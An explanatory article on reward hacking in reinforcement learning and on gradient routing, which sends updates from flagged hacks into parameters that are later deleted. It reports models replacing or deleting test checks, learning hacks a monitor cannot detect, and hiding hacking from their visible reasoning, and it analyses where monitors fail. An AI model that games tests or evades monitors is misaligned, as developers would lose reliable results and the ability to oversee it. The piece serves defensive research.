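# How much reward hacking survives ablation when only some hacks were labelled

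## Reward hacking, routed updates and what ablation leaves behind

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model a high reward in training while defeating the purpose of the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and when the two differ, training strengthens whatever raises the score.

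One response, gradient routing, steers what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes before deployment. But detectors miss some hacks, and those also change the parameters that stay. Researchers have so far published few measurements of how much hacking survives the deletion, or how quickly that amount grows as the detector misses more.

In Countdown-Code, a training environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, the model receives a list of whole numbers and a target, and has to find an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and the target 27, an honest answer is (2 + 7) × 3. The prompt also supplies a solution function with a blank for the expression and a test function that checks the answer. The model has to return both functions, and it earns full reward if the returned solution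 passes the returned test. It can therefore earn full reward whatever it writes in the blank by replacing the supplied test with one that always passes.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, in this environment. With nothing to prevent it, the model learned to swap the test on most of its attempts. It could also hack more subtly by deleting only the check that each number appears once, or by changing the numbers in the puzzle and solving the resulting easier puzzle.

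Commercial models also hack, at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the high end with 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

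### Three uses for a monitor's flags

Developers use a monitor to flag training episodes (complete attempts at a task) as containing a hack. The monitor may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a person reading transcripts. All monitors miss some hacks. Some misses are random, as when a reviewer has time for only one transcript in five. Others come from a blind spot, a kind of hack that the monitor never flags. In Countdown-Code, for example, a rule that flags tests that always pass will catch every swapped test but miss every deleted check.

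A developer can subtract reward from a flagged episode, drop it from training, or let it update only certain parameters.

Penalizing flagged hacks can backfire. A penalty removes the incentive for flagged hacks but not for unflagged ones, so training then strengthens the unflagged ones. If the monitor reads the model's explanations, training can also strengthen ways of writing that hide a hack.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on an effect of this kind, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, Google analysed an existing small training run that fed into no production model. Over the course of training, hacking vocabulary in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by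 a relative 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fair evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

In Google's run the model kept hacking but mentioned it less, whereas in the Countdown-Code experiment the model switched to a different hack. Ward and colleagues deliberately used a monitor that caught every swapped test and nothing else. When they penalised the flagged episodes, the model stopped swapping tests entirely and learned to delete the number check instead, which it did on about 26% of its attempts. The hack rate measured by the monitor was therefore zero. Penalties of other sizes had much the same effect.

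It is not known how often penalties fail like this in ordinary practice. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they picked tasks and monitors for which penalties do fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models that learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. But it also reports that monitors redesigned using these findings cut hack rates from 70–100% to 0% on two further tasks, medical chat and biography writing.

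Filtering drops flagged episodes from training instead of penalising them. The hacks the monitor missed stay in the data with their full reward, and they are then the only hacks the model learns from. In six toy tasks, Ward and colleagues found that filtering and penalising both produced models that hacked almost exclusively in ways the monitor could not detect.

### Routing the update and deleting the result

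The third use of a flag is gradient routing, which changes neither the reward nor the data. After each batch of episodes, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would make well-rewarded episodes more likely. The optimiser ordinarily applies these changes to every parameter, but gradient routing lets the developer choose which parameters each example can change.

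Against reward hacking, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer adds two sets of new parameters to an existing model. One set will stay (the shared parameters, which the research papers call "retain" parameters), and the other will go (the quarantined parameters, or "forget" parameters).
2. The model attempts its tasks with both sets switched on, and each attempt earns its ordinary reward, hack or no hack.
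3. If the monitor flags an episode, the resulting update reaches only the quarantined parameters. Every other episode updates both sets.
4. When training ends, the developer deletes the quarantined parameters, a step known as ablation, and deploys what remains.

The model is therefore allowed to hack during training, and it often does. In the coding experiment it swapped the test on up to 38% of attempts while both sets were active. The main attraction of routing over penalties is that the model gains nothing by getting past the monitor, since a flagged hack earns the same reward as an unflagged one.

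Unflagged episodes update both the quarantined parameters and the rest of the model, because some of these episodes are hacks that went undetected. The quarantined parameters may then take up part of what the model learns from missed hacks, an effect that researchers call absorption. This would not happen if the developer reserved those parameters for known hacks. However, honest episodes also update both sets, so ablation may delete some of the skill that the developer wanted. Most versions of the method therefore include anchor updates, extra training steps with the quarantined parameters switched off, so that the model still works after ablation.

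Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Gradient Routing*, before it was used on reward hacking, as a general way to control where in a network an ability forms. In their simplest demonstration, a small network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redrew the images from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image every time for 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held hardly any information about those digits.

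Every digit in that experiment had a correct label. Cloud and colleagues were more interested in cases where labels are scarce, and they also trained a tiny network to move around a grid with two kinds of target square. They could still separate the two behaviours when only 1% of the training data was labelled. Results like this make routing attractive for reward hacking, where no developer has a complete list of the hacks. But this result came from a toy grid, and how far it carries over to language models has to be measured.

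Some developers might object to routing on principle. Google regards readable reasoning as one of its better safeguards and tries to keep monitors out of training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company as avoiding the use of monitor outputs "as a training signal or intervention". Taken literally, that policy rules out routing as well as penalties, because routing uses a monitor's flag to decide which parameters learn. The argument for treating the two differently is that routing never lowers the reward, so it gives the model no direct incentive to conceal a hack.

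### What the missed hacks do

Suppose a model hacks in 1,000 episodes during training and the monitor flags 900 of them. Those 900 don't change the shared parameters. The other 100 are treated as honest work, so they earn full reward and push the shared parameters towards hacking. If the monitor flags only 200, then 800 episodes push the shared parameters that way. Ablation can't undo these changes, because it deletes only the other set of parameters.

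The label fraction is the share of hacking episodes that the monitor flags, and whose updates are therefore routed. It is 90% in the first case and 20% in the second. The residual is the model's hack rate after ablation. It needs to be compared with the hack rate before training, since some models hack occasionally from the start and routing can't remove behaviour that was already there.

The fraction of hacks labelled does not by itself determine how much reward hacking survives ablation. As Ward and colleagues point out, what the shared parameters learn depends on how often missed hacks occur in training and how much each one changes those parameters. Either quantity could be much smaller than a simple count suggests. In the coding experiment, the model could have exploited a blind spot throughout, but the undetectable hacks never became established. Swapping the test already earned full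 reward, so the model had little to gain from deleting a check.

Pharmacologists and toxicologists have a standard tool for questions like this, the dose-response curve. They give different doses of a substance, keep everything else the same, and plot the size of the effect against the dose. Testing a single dose isn't enough, because a substance that is harmless at one milligram may be harmful at ten.

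Here the dose is the share of hacks that the monitor missed (one minus the label fraction), and the response is the residual. The task, the model and the length of training stay fixed. Three of the possible shapes of the dose-response curve would lead a developer to different decisions. The numbers below are invented, illustrative values for a model that hacked 2% of the time before training.

| Share of hacks missed | Residual if flat | Residual if proportional | Residual if flat, then steep |
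|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 22% | 3% |
| 75% | 2% | 32% | 30% |
| 90% | 3% | 38% | 38% |

A flat curve would be very good news because it would mean that the quarantined parameters hold nearly everything the model learns about hacking, including from hacks the monitor didn't flag. A cheap monitor with poor coverage would then work almost as well as an expensive one.

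One would expect the proportional curve if each missed hack strengthened reward hacking in the shared parameters by a fixed amount, whatever else happened in training. Ablation would still help, but every hack the monitor missed would leave some reward hacking behind, and every improvement in the monitor would reduce what remained by a predictable amount.

With the third shape, routing works well down to some label fraction and then fails over a short range. This possibility is worth taking seriously in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. A hack that earns reward becomes more frequent in later episodes, and if the monitor misses it once, it may well miss it again. Such growth can go unnoticed for a while and then speed up. A developer on the flat part of the curve would get no warning from the residual. The monitor might flag 75% of hacks in testing but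 only 25% a few months later, after the model has found new ones. In the invented example, that drop raises the residual from 2% to 30%.

There is no reason to expect a curve to stay flat all the way to 100% missed. If the monitor flags nothing, every episode updates both sets, and neither is singled out to hold the hacks. Deleting one then removes some of what the model learned, good and bad together. A flat result therefore applies only to the range tested, and measurements that stop at 50% missed cannot distinguish the first column of the table from the third.

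The same task may also have more than one curve. Two monitors can each miss 30% of hacks, one because it checks a random 70% of episodes and the other because it cannot detect one particular trick. With the first monitor, the quarantined parameters receive examples of every type of hack the model uses, while with the second they receive none of that one trick, so whether ablation removes it depends on how much it has in common with the hacks the monitor did flag.

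## Measuring the label fraction and the residual

Two things determine the label fraction: which kinds of hack the model uses, and the monitor's recall on each kind, meaning the share of those hacks that it flags. Let s₁ be the share of all hacking episodes that belong to the first kind, p₁ the monitor's recall on that kind, and so on for the other kinds. The label fraction, c, is then

c = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

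If a model swaps the test in 70% of its hacks and deletes a check in the other 30%, and its monitor flags half of the swapped tests and none of the deleted checks, the label fraction c is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. Perfect recall on swapped tests would raise c to 0.7, but raising it further would require detecting deleted checks. A second monitor that catches 35% of each kind of hack also has a label fraction of 0.35, even though it detects some hacks of both kinds. Anyone who reports c should therefore also report the recall on each kind.

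The shares have to add up to 1, which takes some care when one episode contains several hacks, as is common. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), about 39% of the 517 coding transcripts involved more than one type of hack. One solution is to count each combination as a separate type.

### Recall and false positives

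Recall differs between kinds of hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used six off-the-shelf language models as monitors on about 5,000 transcripts. Four of the stronger monitors gave the right verdict 98–100% of the time on transcripts from tasks where a model could overwrite the code that computes its reward. The same four were right only 54–72% of the time when the hack interfered with the test environment, for instance by changing a timeout, though there were at most 43 such transcripts.

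Those figures are accuracies, which count both hacks caught and honest work correctly passed. Quan and colleagues compared recall across data sources instead of kinds of hack. The four monitors' recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the rest. The datasets differ in length, task and mix of hacks, so the cause is unclear. But a developer who measured recall on short transcripts and trained a model on long ones could overestimate the label fraction by about 25 percentage points.

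Deshpande and colleagues found a similar divide when models had to name the type of hack they had detected. Models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 out of 1 on mechanical tricks such as editing the tests, but between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that a reader can recognise only by understanding the task's purpose, such as using leaked information.

The formula for c does not include false positives, which are honest episodes that the monitor flags. Each false positive sends some honest learning to the quarantined parameters, and ablation deletes it. A monitor that flags every episode has a label fraction of 100% but is useless, because the shared parameters then learn only from anchor updates.

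In *RH-Detect*, the monitors flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of honest transcripts. At those rates, a training run with 9,000 honest episodes would withhold between about 200 and 3,200 of them from the shared parameters. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee a high label fraction. When Deshpande and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, every transcript it flagged contained a hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

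A study of the residual should therefore vary recall while keeping the false positive rate fixed, or vary the two separately. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied them separately when removing knowledge from small language models. They trained models across a grid of recall and false positive rates, so a developer can look up the result for a particular classifier's rates.

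### Nominal and realised label fractions

Nominal recall is the figure that a developer measures on a test set or an experimenter chooses. The realised label fraction is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged during training. The two can differ widely even without any error, because the model's behaviour determines which hacks the monitor has to detect.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity, their word for recall, depends on who takes it. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where it is rarer. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of the stomach infection *Helicobacter pylori*, reports that sensitivity also depends on severity.

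The distinction matters for reading the one published sweep of monitor recall for reward hacking, in which Ward and colleagues set recall to 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% in six toy tasks. These percentages apply only to hacks that the monitor could detect. Each task also had hacks that it couldn't detect, so even at 100% the monitor didn't necessarily catch every hack. We can calculate each task's starting label fraction from the hack rates they report for the model before training.

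| Toy task | Hack rate before training | Part in the blind spot | Starting label fraction at 100% recall | Starting label fraction at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 14.7% | 2.8% | 81% | 40% |
| Questions about cities | 3.7% | 1.5% | 59% | 30% |
| Questions put by a persona | 3.0% | 2.0% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeating a phrase | 0.3% | 0.2% | 33% | 17% |
| Sorting a list | 4.7% | 3.3% | 30% | 15% |
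| Questions about objects | 8.0% | 6.4% | 20% | 10% |

The figure for repeating a phrase is very rough because the rates behind it have only one digit. Even so, a nominal recall of 100% corresponds to starting label fractions from 20% to 81%, so plotting all six tasks at "100%" would put very different fractions at the same point on the axis.

These values also apply only at the start of training. As training strengthens some hacks more than others, the shares in the formula change, and so does c, even if the monitor's recall on each kind stays the same. In the Countdown-Code experiment, the model hacked on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Swapped tests, the only kind the monitor flagged, made up 2.0 percentage points of this, so the label fraction was about 43%. During training with routing, swapped tests rose to as many as 38% of attempts, while the other hacks never rose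 sharply. If the others stayed at around 2.7% of attempts, the label fraction reached about 93%. Under the reward penalty, the model switched to deleting checks, and the label fraction fell to zero.

Recall on a given kind of hack can also drift. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tracked a detector called GRIFT throughout training. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that would make the response more likely and compresses it into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two clusters, and a strong language model reads 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

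In one test, Wang and colleagues used maths problems whose prompts contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. GRIFT worked well early on, but its accuracy fell at around step 20 of training, once more than 90% of responses were hacks. They attribute this to the clustering method, which tends to produce groups of similar size. The share of responses in the "honest" cluster that really were honest fell from 80% at step 5 to 47% at step 20.

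That drop doesn't show that the label fraction collapsed. If 92 of 100 responses are hacks, a monitor that catches 90% of the hacks and never flags honest work will pass about 9 hacks and 8 honest responses. More than half of what it passes is then hacking, although its label fraction is still 90%. Wang and colleagues used F1, an accuracy score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, so their score alone doesn't show how much recall fell.

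GRIFT's F1 score on logic puzzles also fell, from 83% at step 5 to 77% at step 25. By then the responses had formed three clusters, and GRIFT was still dividing them into two. Wang and colleagues consider late detection less important, since a developer would ideally intervene before hacking takes over. But with routing, late misses matter too, because the model may go on hacking until training ends.

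The horizontal axis of a dose-response curve should show the realised label fraction over the whole run, which is the number of flagged hacks divided by the total number of hacks. If a model hacks 100 times in the first half of training and 900 times in the second, and the monitor flags all of the first group and half of the second, the label fraction is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. Averaging the percentages for the two halves would wrongly give 75%. Plotting the label fraction over time also helps, because the monitor may have missed hacks at different stages in two runs with the same overall fraction.

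### Estimating the label fraction by audit

In a toy task, a program can recognise every hack, so computing c only takes division. In ordinary training, nobody knows how many hacks the monitor missed, so a developer has to estimate the number from a sample.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones and need to know how many they missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the standard approach, which is to draw random samples from both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, have someone read them, and scale up the counts. For hacks, the flagged episodes correspond to the retrieved documents.

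Suppose a training run contains 10,000 episodes. The monitor flags 900, and reviewers confirm that all 900 are hacks.

1. The remaining 9,100 episodes are unflagged. Reviewers read a random 400 of them and find 8 hacks, or 2%.
2. If the same rate holds for all 9,100, the monitor missed about 0.02 × 9,100 = 182 hacks.
3. The run therefore contained about 900 + 182 = 1,082 hacks, and the label fraction is 900 / 1,082, or about 83%.

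This estimate is based on only 8 hacks, and another random 400 episodes might have contained 5 or 12. A 95% confidence interval for the rate among unflagged episodes runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or between 79 and 355 missed hacks, so the label fraction could be anywhere from roughly 72% to 92%. If reviewers read four times as many episodes (1,600) and again found hacks in 2%, that range would shrink by roughly half, to about 78% to 88%.

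Small samples are especially risky when missed hacks are rare. If 2% of unflagged episodes are hacks, more than a third of random samples of 50 will contain none. The estimated label fraction would then be 100%, with a 95% interval reaching down to about 58%. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to keep the sample small. A developer who audits the company's own monitor has the same incentive.

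The estimate also tends to be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 25%. Reviewers read 100 documents from the retrieved set and 100 from the 100,000 that the search did not retrieve. Over many repetitions, their estimates average 31%. The usual interval, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve around the estimate, often misses the true value in cases like this. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that models the number of relevant documents in each set separately and then simulates the resulting recall.

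Reviewers can also get a more precise estimate if the monitor gives each episode a suspicion score. They can divide the unflagged episodes into groups by score, sample each group, and add up the estimates. Reading more episodes from groups where hacks are neither very rare nor nearly universal helps most, because those groups contribute most of the uncertainty.

An audit can still have errors that no interval accounts for. If the reviewers share the monitor's blind spot, they will pass the same hacks it did, and the estimate of c will be too high however many episodes they read. This is more likely when the reviewer is a language model. Deshpande and colleagues found that three of their best detectors agreed with one another on 91% of transcripts, and that detectors often passed a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. Reviewers also need to sample from all stages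 of training, for the reasons GRIFT and Countdown-Code illustrate. Eight hacks are too few to estimate the monitor's recall on each kind of hack, so a developer looking for blind spots needs a much larger sample.

### Four measures of the residual

The vertical axis of the curve is the ablated model's hack rate, which the training monitor is unsuited to measure because it would miss the same kinds of hack again. To see what would happen to a developer who had only this monitor to rely on, Ward and colleagues scored each of the Countdown-Code models by its training reward minus twice its flagged hack rate. Among the models trained without routing, the one with the best score had been trained with a penalty and actually hacked on 28% of attempts.

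Some test environments now include an independent check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known opportunities to hack into 89 command-line tasks and adds watchers that record which ones an agent takes. The scoring script reads this record when the agent finishes, so no judge has to interpret the transcript. The watchers can record only the built-in hacks. The benchmark also compares prompts, including some that ask the agent not to hack and some that forbid a specific exploit. A study of the residual has to use the same prompt at every label fraction.

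Once hacks can be counted reliably, the simplest measure is the raw hack rate after ablation, which is the rate a user of the deployed model would encounter.

The excess over the starting model is the hack rate after ablation minus the hack rate before training. It is close to zero if training added no lasting tendency to hack. It can also be negative, as in Countdown-Code, where the rate fell from 4.7% before training to 1.6% after ablation, an excess of −3.1 percentage points.

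A third option is the share of the pre-ablation hacking rate that ablation removed. If a model hacks 40% of the time before ablation and 10% afterwards, the share removed is 75%. This measure describes how well the ablation worked, but it depends heavily on how much the model hacked beforehand. Three invented runs show how the measures can conflict.

| | Before training | Before ablation | After ablation | Excess over start | Share removed |
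|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2% | 80% | 8% | 6 points | 90% |
| Run B | 2% | 10% | 4% | 2 points | 60% |
| Run C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0 points | 75% |

Run A has both the highest share removed and the largest excess, because the model learned to hack so often during training. In run C, ablation removed all the hacking that training had added, yet the share removed is only 75%. The problem gets worse in a sweep because the rate before ablation may also change with the label fraction. The share removed could then rise or fall without any change in the deployed model.

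For a deployment decision, the clearest choice is the raw hack rate after ablation, with the starting rate as a horizontal line on the same graph. The reader can then see both the hacking that remains and the excess. The graph also needs the model's success rate on honest work, because a model too damaged to write working code may hardly hack at all. Error bars are as important here as in the audit, because a model that doesn't hack once in 100 attempts may still have a true hack rate of up to about 3.6%.

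### Leakage

The fourth measure, leakage, is about what the shared parameters learned from each missed example. Shilov and colleagues introduced it to study knowledge rather than reward hacking. They trained small language models on children's stories in English and Spanish and used routing to confine Spanish to the quarantined parameters. Some of the Spanish stories had no label, so training on them also updated the shared parameters.

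To find out how much Spanish got through, they first needed a scale. They trained a series of ordinary models, without routing, on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how badly each model predicted Spanish text. They then ablated a routed model, measured how badly it predicted the same text, and looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. Dividing that amount by the amount of unlabelled Spanish gives the leakage:

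leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run)

In the run where 20% of the Spanish had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007, which means each unlabelled token contributed less than a hundredth as much to the shared parameters as it would have in ordinary training.

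Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. A developer who filters out the labelled Spanish and trains on the rest is training normally on the unlabelled tokens, so all of them count in full. A leakage of 0.007 therefore means that routing let through far less than filtering would have with the same labels.

The published leakage could be lower than the true figure. An ablated model may predict Spanish badly only because it now gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, even though it has kept some knowledge of the language. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in most of their experiments by adjusting the output probabilities after training, but they left the correction out when they measured leakage, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

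Leakage can also mislead someone who reads it as the total amount learned. It is a rate per missed token, so the total is leakage multiplied by the number of tokens missed. If leakage stayed at 0.01 and 1% of the Spanish were missed (about 7 million tokens), the model would learn as much from those tokens as from 72,000 tokens of ordinary training. If 40% were missed (about 287 million), it would learn as much as from 2.9 million, a fortyfold increase with no change in leakage. Shilov and colleagues' largest model had low leakage, between 0.005 and 0.02, for missed shares up to 40%, but the total could still grow a great deal over that range.

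Whether such growth matters depends on how the behaviour responds to more examples. Suppose leakage for reward hacking were also 0.01. Leaving 100 hacks unlabelled would then have the same effect as training normally on one hack, and leaving 800 unlabelled would be like training on eight. Eight might have no effect, or might be enough for the model to learn a hack. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the hack rate after ablation, not just leakage.

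Leakage is also harder to compute for reinforcement learning. Shilov and colleagues could choose how much Spanish to train each ordinary model on. In reinforcement learning, an experimenter cannot simply set up a run with exactly 500 hacks in it, and Ward and colleagues report hack rates instead. The calculation would be easier for a model that learns from a fixed set of transcripts, because the experimenter can decide how many contain hacks.

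## Why missed hacks may not reach the shared parameters

Ward and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could keep missed hacks from teaching the shared parameters much. What those parameters learn from missed hacks is roughly a product:

learning = (number of missed hacks) × (size of each update) × (share of the update that goes to the shared parameters)

Preempted exploration reduces the number of missed hacks, inoculation reduces the size of each update, and absorption reduces the share that goes to the shared parameters. These quantities multiply, so halving all three leaves an eighth of the learning. But each mechanism depends on its own conditions, and changing the monitor or training method can remove one of them without warning.

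### Preempted exploration

Reinforcement learning strengthens an attempt only if it did better than the alternatives. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm Ward and colleagues used, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. To calculate each attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The larger the advantage, the more training reinforces the attempt.

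Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a Countdown-Code puzzle. One attempt deletes the number check and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The average reward is about 0.06, so the attempt that deletes the check is 0.94 above average. Later in training, 11 of the other 15 attempts swap the test and also earn 1. The average is now 0.75, so an attempt that deletes the check is only 0.25 above it. When these differences are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the attempt's advantage is about a seventh of what it was.

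Routing makes this possible because the model is still rewarded for swapping tests, so swapped tests become common. In each attempt where the model swaps tests, it might otherwise have deleted a check.

Ward and colleagues' version of GRPO reduces the effect. It leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so the advantages of the attempts that update the shared parameters sum to zero. In the example, training would compare the attempt that deleted the check only with the other unflagged attempts, which all failed, and its advantage would fall by about half instead of six-sevenths.

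The Countdown-Code results are good evidence for preemption, because deleting checks became an established hack under the reward penalty but not under routing. The task, monitor and available hacks were the same, and the most important difference was whether the flagged hack still earned its reward.

Preemption can't explain every success of routing, though. In some of the six toy tasks, the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. Preemption is also impossible when a model learns from a fixed set of transcripts, because the model doesn't choose which hacks appear in them.

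Preemption also helps only against blind spots. If a monitor misses half of all swapped tests at random, the flagged and missed hacks are the same trick, so they become more common together. A sweep that lowers recall at random therefore measures how well routing works with little help from preemption. Protection against a blind spot could also disappear partway through a run if the developer fixed the test-swapping loophole but left the check exposed, because deleting the check would become worthwhile again.

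### Inoculation

The name comes from inoculation prompting, a technique in which the developer instructs a model to misbehave during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The instruction already makes the misbehaviour likely, so training has less to change in the model itself. With gradient routing, the quarantined parameters can have the same effect:

1. Flagged hacks train the quarantined parameters to hack.
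2. Both sets of parameters are on during training, so the whole model now gives hacks a high probability.
3. When the monitor misses a hack, training tries to make that hack more likely. It is already likely, so the update is small.

The reduction can be large. When the model can only hack or not hack, a rewarded hack pushes it towards hacking in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability of hacking. This factor is 0.95 when the model hacks 5% of the time and 0.05 when it hacks 95% of the time.

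In reinforcement learning, however, a model that is more likely to hack also produces more hacks. The total push over many attempts is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the hack rate. This is about 0.05 at a hack rate of 5%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. A model that hacks half the time gets about five times as much total push from its hacks as it did at 5%, although each hack contributes less. Inoculation protects more dependably when the transcripts are fixed, because the number of hacks can't grow.

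The quarantined parameters must also make the missed hack likely, not just the hacks that the monitor flagged. Random misses meet this condition automatically, but a blind spot meets it only if learning the flagged hacks makes the model more inclined to use the missed one.

Ward and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. They took models trained with routing in Countdown-Code and tested them on LeetCode programming problems with editable tests. With both sets of parameters on, the models hacked on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. Most often they hard-coded the answers the visible tests expected, which isn't possible in Countdown-Code. After ablation, the rate was 9.9%. But the LeetCode prompts had almost the same layout as the Countdown-Code prompts. In four of five variants with less similar prompts, the hack rate with both sets on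 stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's. The quarantined parameters had learned something broader than swapping tests, but its effect depended heavily on the prompt.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing a small, labelled part of the data seemed to confine a much broader ability. In their account, training on the labelled examples builds features in the quarantined region that are also active on related unlabelled examples. These features improve the model's predictions on the unlabelled examples, so training then does little to build the same features elsewhere.

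This account includes what Ward and colleagues call inoculation, since better predictions produce smaller updates. They use "absorption" more narrowly, for how an update divides between the two sets of parameters. An update on a missed hack may strengthen hacking features that already exist in the quarantined parameters instead of creating new ones in the shared parameters. Cloud and colleagues also suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it.

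An update might favour existing features because weights in a stronger pathway have larger gradients. Suppose a pathway's contribution to hacking is the product of two weights, one for how strongly it responds to an opportunity to hack and one for how much that response affects the output. Let both weights be 1 in the quarantined parameters and 0.1 in the shared parameters. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the same small training signal changes the quarantined weights 10 times as much as the shared ones. Each change also has 10 times the effect on the product, so the quarantined pathway's contribution changes 100 times as much. If both pathways started with the same weights, their contributions would change equally.

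Absorption also depends on how the developer builds the two sets. A popular way to add parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a compact correction to an existing weight matrix. When two LoRAs are applied to the same matrix, their corrections add together. In the extreme case, if each correction could be any matrix, an unflagged episode would update both identically and absorption could not occur. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this problem in ordinary LoRAs, and in their tests LoRAs did separate behaviours less well. They therefore gave each set its own extra neurons, with separate connections in and out.

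### A simple model of the residual

The short algebraic model below illustrates how these mechanisms could change the dose-response curve. It is not a published result, and its outputs are not measurements.

It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because separate influences on a probability can be added on this scale. A hack rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 4.7% has about −3.0, and 95% has about +2.9. Let the log-odds of hacking be

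z₀ + r + q

where z₀ is the value before training, r is the contribution of the shared parameters and q is the contribution of the quarantined ones. Both r and q start at zero.

A missed hack raises r and q by the same small amount, g. A flagged hack raises only q, but by 2g. This follows Ward and colleagues, who double the quarantined parameters' update on flagged episodes. Without the doubling, a flagged hack would change only one of two equally large sets of parameters and be reinforced about half as much as usual. The monitor would then discourage the hacks it flags, much as a penalty does.

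1. Every hack raises the total by 2g, whether or not the monitor flags it. If training raises the log-odds by L in all, it takes L/2g hacks.
2. With a label fraction of c, the monitor misses (1 − c) × L/2g of them.
3. Each miss adds g to the shared parameters, so r ends at L(1 − c)/2.
4. Ablation sets q to zero, which leaves log-odds of z₀ + L(1 − c)/2.

Suppose the model hacks on 4.7% of attempts before training, as in Countdown-Code, and on 95% by the end. L is then about 5.95. At a label fraction of 50%, r is 5.95 × 0.5 / 2, or about 1.49. The log-odds after ablation are −3.01 + 1.49 = −1.52, which is a hack rate of 18%. The table lists this result under "Equal pushes", along with results from two versions of the calculation that include absorption.

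| Label fraction | Equal pushes | Shared push cut to a tenth | Pushes proportional to current strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 18% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 32% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 42% | 6.1% | 18% |
| 0% | 49% | 6.2% | 49% |

With equal pushes, the residual hacking rate rises steadily with the share of hacks missed, with no threshold. Missing one hack in five adds about 3 percentage points, and missing half adds about 13. Even with no labels, ablation lowers the rate from 95% to 49%, because it removes half of what training added to the log-odds.

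In this model, preempted exploration raises c. If the pushes are equal and z₀ and L stay the same, the estimated rise in c in Countdown-Code, from 43% to about 93%, would by itself lower the residual from 21% to 6%.

Inoculation makes g smaller as hacking becomes more likely. This doesn't change the residual if the label fraction stays constant during training. The pushes to r and q shrink together, so training needs more hacks to reach 95%, but the shared parameters still receive the same proportion of the total.

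Early misses, however, do more damage than late ones, because they happen before the quarantined parameters have learned to hack. If each push is proportional to 1 − p, about 84% of the hacks in the run happen after the hack rate has passed 50%. A monitor that flags every hack up to that point and none afterwards labels only 16% of the run's hacks, but the residual is 18%. If the same proportion of misses were spread evenly through training, the residual would be 38%.

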